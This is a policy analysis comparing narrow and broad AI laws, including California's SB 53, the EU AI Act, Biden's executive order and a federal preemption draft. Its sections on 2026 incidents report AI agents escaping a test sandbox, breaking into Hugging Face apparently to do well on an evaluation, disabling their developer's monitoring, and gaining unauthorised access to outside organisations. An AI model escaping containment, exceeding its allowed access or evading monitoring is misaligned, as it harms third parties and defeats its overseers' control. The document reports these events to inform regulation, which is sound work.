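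Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 as a bill on whistleblowers and public computing. He added the duties on safety frameworks and incidents after Newsom's expert group had published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

The bill's sponsors also work on issues it does not cover. The California Legislature's floor analysis lists Encode, which has worked on laws against sexual deepfakes, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns for guaranteed income. Both were willing to support a statute that left out those subjects, much as Yudkowsky and Soares hope their allies will be.

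### What the bills lost on the way

Technology companies, including OpenAI, strongly opposed SB 1047. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom called for regulation based on evidence and objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems. The R Street Institute quotes this objection with approval.

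In his message, Newsom also criticised the bill as too narrow. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He wanted lawmakers to consider whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data, which would have brought the bill closer to covering ordinary harms. Yet the law he signed a year later also covers only the largest models.

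SB 53 became weaker in other ways before it reached him. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits of whether companies followed their own protocols, according to another California Assembly analysis, but the final law dropped them. The earlier version had already replaced SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down with a requirement to disclose whether they could. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to industry lobbying.

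Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that without audits, the attorney general has to learn of violations from the press, whistleblowers or his own suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

New York's bill had a similar history. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom had offered his law as a blueprint for other states. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought most of New York's bill into line with SB 53, removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

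These bills were weakened even though they left out jobs and deepfakes. A catastrophe law covers few companies, but they are rich and well organised, and they care about every clause.

### The same governor and the workplace bills

California's 2025 session at first seems to support isolationism. Newsom signed SB 53 in September and two weeks later vetoed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated systems in employment decisions, and barred them from relying solely on such systems to discipline or dismiss anyone. One might think Newsom would have vetoed SB 53 if Wiener had included those rules in it.

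Governor Newsom's stated objection to SB 7 was to how it treated employers. He thought its notice requirements were unfocused and would apply to any business that used even innocuous software, and he pointed to new privacy regulations that already addressed some of the same issues. SB 7 would have affected employers across California, while SB 53 affects a handful of AI developers. SB 53 also cost those developers little because, as Brookings notes, it largely wrote into law what they already claimed to do.

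Subject alone doesn't explain what happened to other bills from that session either. Newsom signed SB 243, on companion chatbots, and AB 621, on sexual deepfakes. He vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots, because he feared it would amount to a ban. Bills on everyday misuse could therefore become law, as long as they were moderate. AB 1018, a broad bill on automated decisions in areas such as work and housing, never reached Newsom.

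A year later, Newsom signed SB 947, which revived SB 7's limit on automated dismissals. He has thus treated the two subjects in much the same way. He vetoed an ambitious bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 and signed a lighter one in 2025, then vetoed a bill on automated management in 2025 and signed its successor in 2026. A habit of rejecting a first bill and accepting a more cautious second one would explain these decisions at least as well as catastrophic risk being easier to legislate on than work.

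He also addressed the wider economic questions separately, by signing an executive order on AI and the workforce in May 2026. According to DLA Piper (2026), the order directs agencies to study worker ownership and programs that would spend part of AI companies' revenue on projects the market would neglect. Its preamble cites the expert report on frontier AI, but the order does not change SB 53 (Governor of California, 2026).

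### A break-in below the reporting threshold

SB 53 was first seriously tested in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. Researchers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour and confined the models to a sandbox with no internet access. Agents running on the models found a previously unknown flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to get information that would help them do well on the evaluation. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days.

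Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own tests, according to KQED. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. The breach exposed five customer datasets, but nobody was hurt.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold", though one might expect a law on catastrophic AI risk to require a report of it.

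Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law all define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that define a catastrophe. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

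Arnold and Llerena think the break-in may meet parts of that test. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and nobody had designed their evaluation to elicit an attack on a real company. But it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI or simply used every means they had. It is harder still to show that an attack with little financial damage and no injuries materially raised the risk of mass death. Officials would often need a detailed report to settle these questions, but the law requires one only after they are settled.

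The law covers less than Wiener's office had led people to expect. While the bill was before the legislature, a California Senate press release listed major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model among the incidents that companies would have to report within 15 days. The law covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. This is plausible, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. But the behaviour also had to increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could still have argued that the law didn't apply. SB 1047's audits might have made more difference. OpenAI let outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research study the incident, but they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards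 had worked. Auditors with a legal mandate could more easily have refused such terms.

### What the public can see

The break-in is only one case, and much of what ordinarily happens under SB 53 is not public. Large developers send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly totals of incident reports without naming companies. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also requires the office to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A low total could mean that little went wrong, that the law's definition of an incident excluded most of what did, or that companies failed to report incidents.

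Safety frameworks are easier to inspect because companies must publish them, but a published framework does not show whether the company follows it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the law as a way to collect evidence for better laws later. It recommends strengthening independent evaluation and making sure the government hears about serious incidents. By that standard, SB 53 should have been most useful when something surprising happened. But in the summer of 2026, most of the evidence came from the victim, OpenAI's voluntary statements and investigators OpenAI had invited.

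### The suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it misled the public about its precautions.

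The complaint's caption lists two legal bases, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both general laws that long predate frontier AI. The state did not bring the case as an enforcement action under SB 53, its catastrophic-risk law. A breach of SB 53 could in principle still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. SB 53 could also help indirectly, because a court could compare a company's conduct with the framework the law required it to publish.

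SB 53 overlaps considerably with Bonta's case against OpenAI. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, while Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring its internal policies and making deceptive promises about safety. One plausible reason to prefer the older laws is that they don't require him to prove anything about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They also offer different remedies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

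The fines could be small. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the suit names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could reach a far higher figure by counting every customer OpenAI misled.

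According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office complains that OpenAI still withheld most of what it asked for. Even so, the state learned more about the number of incidents from the investigation than OpenAI had told the public.

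OpenAI disputes the suit. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that it singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims, and public nuisance law is an unusual way to regulate software testing, so the older laws may be less useful than they look.

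An integrationist could find some support in this case, because very general laws covered an incident that the specialised law did not, and nobody had to decide whether to class it as catastrophe or ordinary hacking. An isolationist can reply that SB 53 left those general laws in place, so California has both a narrow statute on catastrophe and a general law on unfair business.

### Tightening the law without widening it

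In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by covering models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company defined such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This definition would include the attack on Hugging Face. It might not include an incident OpenAI disclosed later, in which agents disabled the company's own monitoring, because no third party was involved.

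Newsom went further in September, issuing an order that, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), came out two days after Bonta's suit. Under them, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing from training through deployment, and collect reports on more kinds of incident. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Most of these proposals would require legislation.

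Apart from the cap, much of this resembles SB 1047. None of the listed measures concerns jobs, wages or deepfakes. Because the laws were separate, officials could propose repairs to the safety law without reopening the workplace laws that Newsom had signed seven weeks earlier. If one statute had contained both, employers who disliked the dismissal rules could have used the repairs as a chance to weaken those rules.

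However, some of the arrangements for checking compliance will cover both catastrophic risk and other AI harms, a modest form of integration that does not extend to the statutes. Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry covers auditors who assess compliance with state law, so it could in principle list people who test for bioweapons risk alongside people who test hiring software for bias.

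### How much depended on scope

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* credits SB 53's success to its narrowness, but it mainly praises the law for requiring disclosure rather than setting technical requirements or requiring approval before release. A law can be narrow in subject and very demanding, as SB 1047 was, or cover many subjects with duties as undemanding as SB 53's. Both bills were narrow, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, which suggests that he cared more about how demanding the duties were than about how many subjects they covered.

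The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of scope. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, Newsom's expert group reported, Wiener negotiated with the industry, and AI became more capable. SB 53 and SB 7 differed in subject, in the number of businesses they covered and in who opposed them. A better test would be for the same legislature to vote on two equally strong safety bills, one of which also covered jobs, but nothing close to that has happened in California or New York.

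The failure to catch the break-in is also weak evidence against narrow laws. Agents escaping their developer's control are central to catastrophic risk, and adding chapters on layoffs and fraud to SB 53 would not have made the incident reportable. The law defines reportable incidents mostly by whether people have already been hurt. Lawmakers could have kept the law's subject the same and required reports of near misses, as aviation regulators do.

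But the narrow scope may have made that mistake more likely. A legislator who decides that a law is only about mass death will tend to write mass death into its thresholds, including the one for sending a short report to the state. The drafter of a general law on AI accidents would have had less reason to start from 50 casualties, and might have thought sooner about a break-in that hurt nobody.

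## Laws and orders that combine the concerns

The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers hiring software, sexual deepfakes and catastrophic risk in one law. The 2021 proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, had no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators added these during the negotiations, so the rules on catastrophic risk became part of a law that was already well advanced. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models. Because one law covered all these subjects, the dispute threatened the whole act for several weeks, including the parts on hiring.

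### Notice for workers, tests for models

The Act classes software as high-risk if employers use it to filter job applications, decide whom to promote or dismiss, allocate tasks according to personal traits, or monitor performance. Makers of this software must manage risks such as bias. Employers who use it must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024). They must also tell workers and their representatives before they start using it, but the Act gives workers no veto. The Act leaves existing duties to consult workers in place, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92*, and member countries may pass laws that protect workers better.

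None of these rules concerns the loss of jobs to AI. The Act would apply if a company used software to choose which bookkeepers to dismiss, but it would not restrict the layoffs if the company replaced all its bookkeepers with software.

The Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Developers must test these models, protect them from theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. National authorities enforce most of the workplace rules, while the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

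### Four risks that developers must always assess

The legal definition of systemic risk is broad. It covers risks that are specific to the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread widely. Mass unemployment might qualify, and so might discrimination by a model that thousands of employers use.

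Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four risks that developers must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
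- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people

The last of these need not kill anyone, so even the short list is a little wider than the catastrophes in SB 53.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and must consider examples that include threats to economic security, discrimination, concentration of power, and intimate images made without consent. A developer whose new model could do most bookkeeping would therefore have to consider whether the risk to economic security was specific to advanced capabilities, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale. If it decided that the risk failed any of these tests, it could leave it out of the rest of its assessment, which it could not do with bioweapons.

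The Code therefore creates something close to a separate regime for catastrophe within a general law. The chairs of its safety and security chapter say the chapter covers one subset of the Act's duties, for providers of the most advanced models, in a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies can accept this chapter alone. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, but X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta signed nothing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

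### Delays for hiring, new bans on deepfakes

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the rules on hiring software were due to apply.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on most emotion recognition at work | February 2025 | Unchanged |
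| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for hiring and management software, including notice to workers | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for AI in products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

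The stated reason for the delays was that technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The regime for general-purpose models depended much less on either, since it already had the Code and a central office. The EU could therefore postpone one part of the Act without changing the other, which is what an isolationist would want from separate laws.

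Legislators delayed employers' duty to tell staff that software will be used to assess them, because it is in the same block of rules as the technical requirements. Employers do not need a technical standard to meet this duty. In this case, grouping different workplace rules together harmed workers more than grouping workplace issues with catastrophic risk did.

The amendments left the catastrophe rules mostly intact, but they removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it through a formal act. The Commission can no longer use that power to extend the Code to companies that have not signed it, such as Meta, though Meta must still obey the Act itself.

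### When an incident counts

The Act has one definition of a serious incident for all AI systems. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, the definition includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. By contrast, the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold in California's SB 53.

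The European rules seem to have covered at least one comparable incident. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The journalist Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that officials in Brussels admitted OpenAI had failed to send a report the Act required. This is some evidence that a law covering ordinary harms will set a lower threshold for reporting, but a lower threshold has limits, since OpenAI still didn't report the incident.

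### Testing before a model is on the market

Sharing definitions with ordinary product rules has also made enforcement harder. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), relying on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Without naming the companies, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said such requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

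Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €50 billion in annual turnover could be fined €1.5 billion, far more than SB 53 allows for a violation. The Act's breadth doesn't explain the difference, since the narrow SB 1047 also had large penalties.

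However, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this means it covers neither incident. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Joana Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

The Commission has several possible replies:

- The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face is a real company. However, *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the Act sets out procedures for approved tests outside the laboratory but never defines real-world conditions in general. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a sandbox, so it could argue that this was a laboratory test that went wrong.
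- The Commission maintains that developers must manage systemic risk "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code takes a similar view, and both companies signed it, but a voluntary code cannot extend the reach of the law.
- One of the two OpenAI models in the test had already been released. If OpenAI was selling it in the EU, an exemption for work done before a model reaches the market should not protect the company's handling of that model.

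An earlier paper, *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), warned researchers not to assume that the exceptions would cover them, and no court has settled whether they do.

The exemption makes sense for hiring software. A university that tests an experimental program on old job applications does little harm until an employer uses the program to reject someone. But an agent that can break out of a test can do harm before anyone buys it. The drafters applied the same exemption to both. They could have excluded the most capable models from it without removing the workplace rules, so a combined law need not have this gap. The gap may be easier to overlook, though, when most of the products a law covers are harmless until they are sold.

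### One office with several jobs

The AI Office is also a test of whether one enforcer can handle these concerns together. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The July amendments broadened the Office's work to include supervising many AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or corporate group that developed the model, as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Office that checks a model for help with bioweapons could therefore also supervise a hiring assistant that the developer built on that model, unless an exception for sector regulators applied.

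An advantage of this arrangement is that a developer cannot tell one regulator that a fault lies in the model and another that it lies in the product. The amendments also entitle national bodies that enforce rights, including equality bodies, to request documents from the authority supervising a system. An office examining the hiring assistant might therefore have to share what it finds about bias, even if its staff were more interested in cyberattacks.

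But the Office must answer within four months when national authorities ask it to act against a system it supervises, while there may be no one pressing it to investigate a danger that has not yet materialised. It has been asking developers for missing training-data summaries while examining the summer's break-ins. The amendments urge the Commission to provide enough permanent expert staff, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says the Office still needs more resources. So far there is no good evidence that work on ordinary harms has displaced work on catastrophe, or the reverse. The enforcement powers are only four months old, and the first major cases concern agents that escaped control.

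### AlgorithmWatch's objection to ranking extinction first

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, makes a general case against giving long-term risk special treatment. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to frameworks that treat preventing extinction as categorically more important than present harms.

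Loi and colleagues mainly object to a calculation in which even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction can appear more valuable than any improvement in people's lives today, because trillions of people might live in the future. They think the result looks more precise than it is, since the probabilities are personal judgements about events without precedent. They add that such a calculation leaves no proper place for rights, which a government should not violate merely because the total benefits are large.

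They also think such frameworks neglect dangers with complicated causes. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to coordinate, and humanity then cannot deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster from misaligned AI, though they acknowledge that the suspected bias against such causal chains needs empirical research. The example resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk and supports designing policies together for the same reason.

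The paper is less persuasive when it argues that talk of superintelligence suits AI companies because it does not threaten their business models. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which was entirely about catastrophic risk, and the AI Act's rules on systemic risk could cost a developer billions. A safety law can also be justified without appealing to trillions of future people. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing millions of people within ten years can support strict testing for the sake of people alive now.

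The objection is also mostly to ranking the concerns, and a legislature can pass separate laws without doing that. It could protect workers by giving their regulator a budget that the catastrophe regulator cannot draw on. AlgorithmWatch might still have reason to worry, because the AI Act's rules on models applied on time while its protections for job applicants were delayed by 16 months. But the EU also added bans on sexual deepfakes to the Act, so it has not consistently put present harms last.

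### Reporting by developers and advice for employers

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, was the broadest American attempt to combine these concerns. It gave dozens of federal bodies more than 100 tasks in areas including safety and security, workers, equity and civil rights, consumers, and privacy.

The safety section required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected it from theft, and what their safety tests found. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. This gave the safety section legal force that the section on workers largely lacked. The Labor Department could not use defence powers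 to demand figures on layoffs, even though the same order covered both subjects.

The sections produced quite different things before the order ended.

| Section | Main results |
|---|---|
| Safety | Some developers reported to the Commerce Department. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it. Its new AI Safety Institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements. |
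| Workers | The president's economists published a study of AI and the labour market. The Labor Department issued principles and best practices for employers, who did not have to follow them. |
| Equity | The housing department explained how discrimination law applies to software that screens tenants. Other agencies issued guidance on hiring by federal contractors and on public benefits. |

Mostly different agencies carried out these sections, so the sections probably competed little for specialist staff. They did compete for the White House's attention, but most agencies reported completing their early tasks on time. The difference in what the tasks required mattered more. The Labor Department could finish a list of principles in months, while a binding reporting rule needed a proposal, public comments and a final decision, and the administration ran out of time to finish it.

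### What outlived the order

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's entire order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office, so developers no longer had to report under it. Three days later, a second order told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind each action that conflicted with the new policy.

The AI Safety Institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The White House also replaced Biden's rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The new rules still required testing, human oversight and a way to appeal when a use significantly affects people's rights or safety. Congress had separately required guidance on agencies' use of AI, which probably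 helped these rules survive.

Workers lost less than one might expect, because the order had given them few binding protections. Trump's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 asked the Labor Department to study AI's effects on jobs and support retraining, but dropped the earlier emphasis on unions and job quality. Equity fared worst, as the same plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's framework for managing AI risk.

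### Whether breadth doomed the order

Some evidence suggests that the order's equity section contributed to the repeal of its safety section. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order partly because it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology", a complaint that hardly applies to reports on bioweapons tests. Trump's replacement order called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". His administration also discarded the language on equity but kept a body that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

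But the platform also complained that the order hindered innovation, and many Republicans objected to the safety section. They thought Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act, a law for emergencies and national defence, to regulate commercial software. If equity had been the only problem, Trump could have reissued the reporting requirement by itself. He didn't in 2025, even though his own officials kept the testing body because they took AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons seriously. This is the best evidence that a narrower order would also have been revoked.

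A national security memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024 offers a rough comparison. Among other things, it directed the AI Safety Institute to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. Trump did not revoke it on his first day, but he ordered a review of all such memoranda from Biden's presidency. It may have escaped immediate revocation because it focused on security, or simply because Trump's staff handled national security documents by a different procedure.

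The legal form of Biden's order probably mattered more than its breadth. Changing the AI Act required the European Parliament and the member governments to agree on a text, and they went through it clause by clause, delaying some rules and tightening others. Trump could revoke Biden's order by signing one of his own. He revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once, on subjects from immigration to climate change, and he could easily have included a separate order on safety reporting.

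## Bargaining over federal AI law in the United States

A president can undo an executive order by signing another, so anyone who wants lasting federal rules on AI has to get them through Congress. The AI industry's main request to Congress is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, because one national rule is easier to follow than fifty. Supporters of safety rules can therefore offer preemption in exchange for audits and reports. This is a form of issue linkage, in which agreement on one matter depends on agreement on another.

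Federal preemption of state law makes it difficult to legislate on catastrophic risk alone. An act could require developers to guard only against pathogens and loss of control, yet still cancel state rules on hiring software, chatbots for children and voice-cloning scams. A member of Congress who cares only about catastrophe must then decide how many of those rules to give up in exchange for a federal audit. People who care mainly about the state rules also have a strong reason to fight over the safety law.

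### A freeze with nothing in return

In 2025 Republicans tried to preempt state AI laws without offering any safety rules. A clause in their budget bill would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, supporters of the clause tried to compromise on five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

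The clause threatened every kind of state AI law, so people with different causes had the same reason to oppose it. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wanted Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead. Two affiliates of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center warned that a moratorium would paralyse innovation in responsible governance. Child safety groups, unions and populists of both parties also opposed it. The breadth of the opposition may have decided the outcome, but the 99 to 1 vote is weak evidence of that, because senators often abandon a clause once they can see it will lose.

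The Trump administration kept pursuing the same goal without Congress. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered his science office to recommend a law that would preempt state AI laws that conflict with his policy, and the White House released a framework for one in March, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The Justice Department also intervened in a legal challenge to Colorado's AI law, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day and that a court blocked it three days later. The state's lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement.

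Nobody traded Colorado's rules for a federal safety law. Some state protections will be lost whether or not Congress makes a deal, so the people who want to keep them would give up slightly less by accepting one.

### What Trahan and Obernolte agreed

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a preemption bill and eventually persuaded Lori Trahan. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, she wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. In June 2026 they released the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft with separate titles on frontier AI and the workforce.

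Its safety rules resemble those in California's SB 53 but go further. Large developers would have to let licensed private auditors check their compliance and their handling of catastrophic risk every six months, and could face fines of up to $1 million a day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department could set minimum quality standards, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would run the regime, could receive $100 million a year, up from $15 million now.

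The draft also defines a critical safety incident differently. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the definition does not require actual harm, so OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the threshold. But the definition leaves out models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, which the state laws include.

In return, for three years, states could not make or enforce laws that specifically regulate AI model development. They could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office described the effect on particular state laws, and the Future of Privacy Forum identified some harder cases.

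| State rules | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk laws in California, New York and Illinois | Federal duties replace them, and state attorneys general can help enforce those duties |
| California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data | Overridden |
| California's requirement that large AI companies watermark AI-generated media | Partly overridden |
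| General laws on civil rights, workplaces, privacy and child sexual abuse material | Still in force |
| A chatbot law that obliges a developer to train or test a model differently | Unclear |

The draft would therefore mostly replace state laws on catastrophic risk with a federal one. It would threaten rules on work, children and discrimination mainly where they regulate how a developer builds a model. That could still matter a lot. A state that wants to prevent biased hiring software may require the maker to document and assess it before selling it, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as regulating development.

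The draft would have done the most damage to the states' power to improve their safety laws. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that states could not have required testing before a model's release. In November, after the break-in, officials in California recommended independent testing from training onwards. The draft would have barred states from requiring this for three years.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the federal center's authority would also end three years after enactment. Trahan's office presents the end of preemption as a way to make Congress revisit the subject. Congress might do so, but it could also renew preemption and let the center lapse, since companies would lobby hard for preemption and fewer people would lobby for an office that licenses auditors.

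Workers would get information and training. Employers would have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor, name the AI involved and estimate its share of the job losses. The Labor Department would study AI's effects on work, and grants would fund teaching people about AI. These measures would not prevent layoffs or compensate people who lost their jobs.

### "Amazing Grace" in Massachusetts

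Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that works on AI safety among other issues, began campaigning against preemption before Trahan had published anything. In May it started a petition in her state with partners including Public Citizen and Encode. On June 1, three days before the draft came out, it launched advertisements asking her constituents to call her. The petition had more than 4,000 signatures by then, according to MacKenzie in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*.

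One advertisement played "Amazing Grace" over headlines such as "Chatbot May Have Advised Gunman in School Shooting", according to MASSterList's *Keller on states' rights and a bizarre AI battle*. Another accused Trahan of siding with "AI oligarchs" who wanted to roll back civil rights.

Once the draft was out, ARI's president, Brad Carson, said it turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. That describes its treatment of catastrophic risk well, but is much less accurate for most laws on children and civil rights, which the draft was meant to leave alone. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the clause, and the Office of State Senator Michael Moore (2026) had helped ARI organise the letter. ARI's statement about it, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*, answered this objection by predicting that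 technology companies would use the clause in court against state laws it was never meant to reach. Companies probably would try, and even a suit they lost could delay a law for a year or more. A clearer clause could reduce that danger, but the advertisements did not ask for one.

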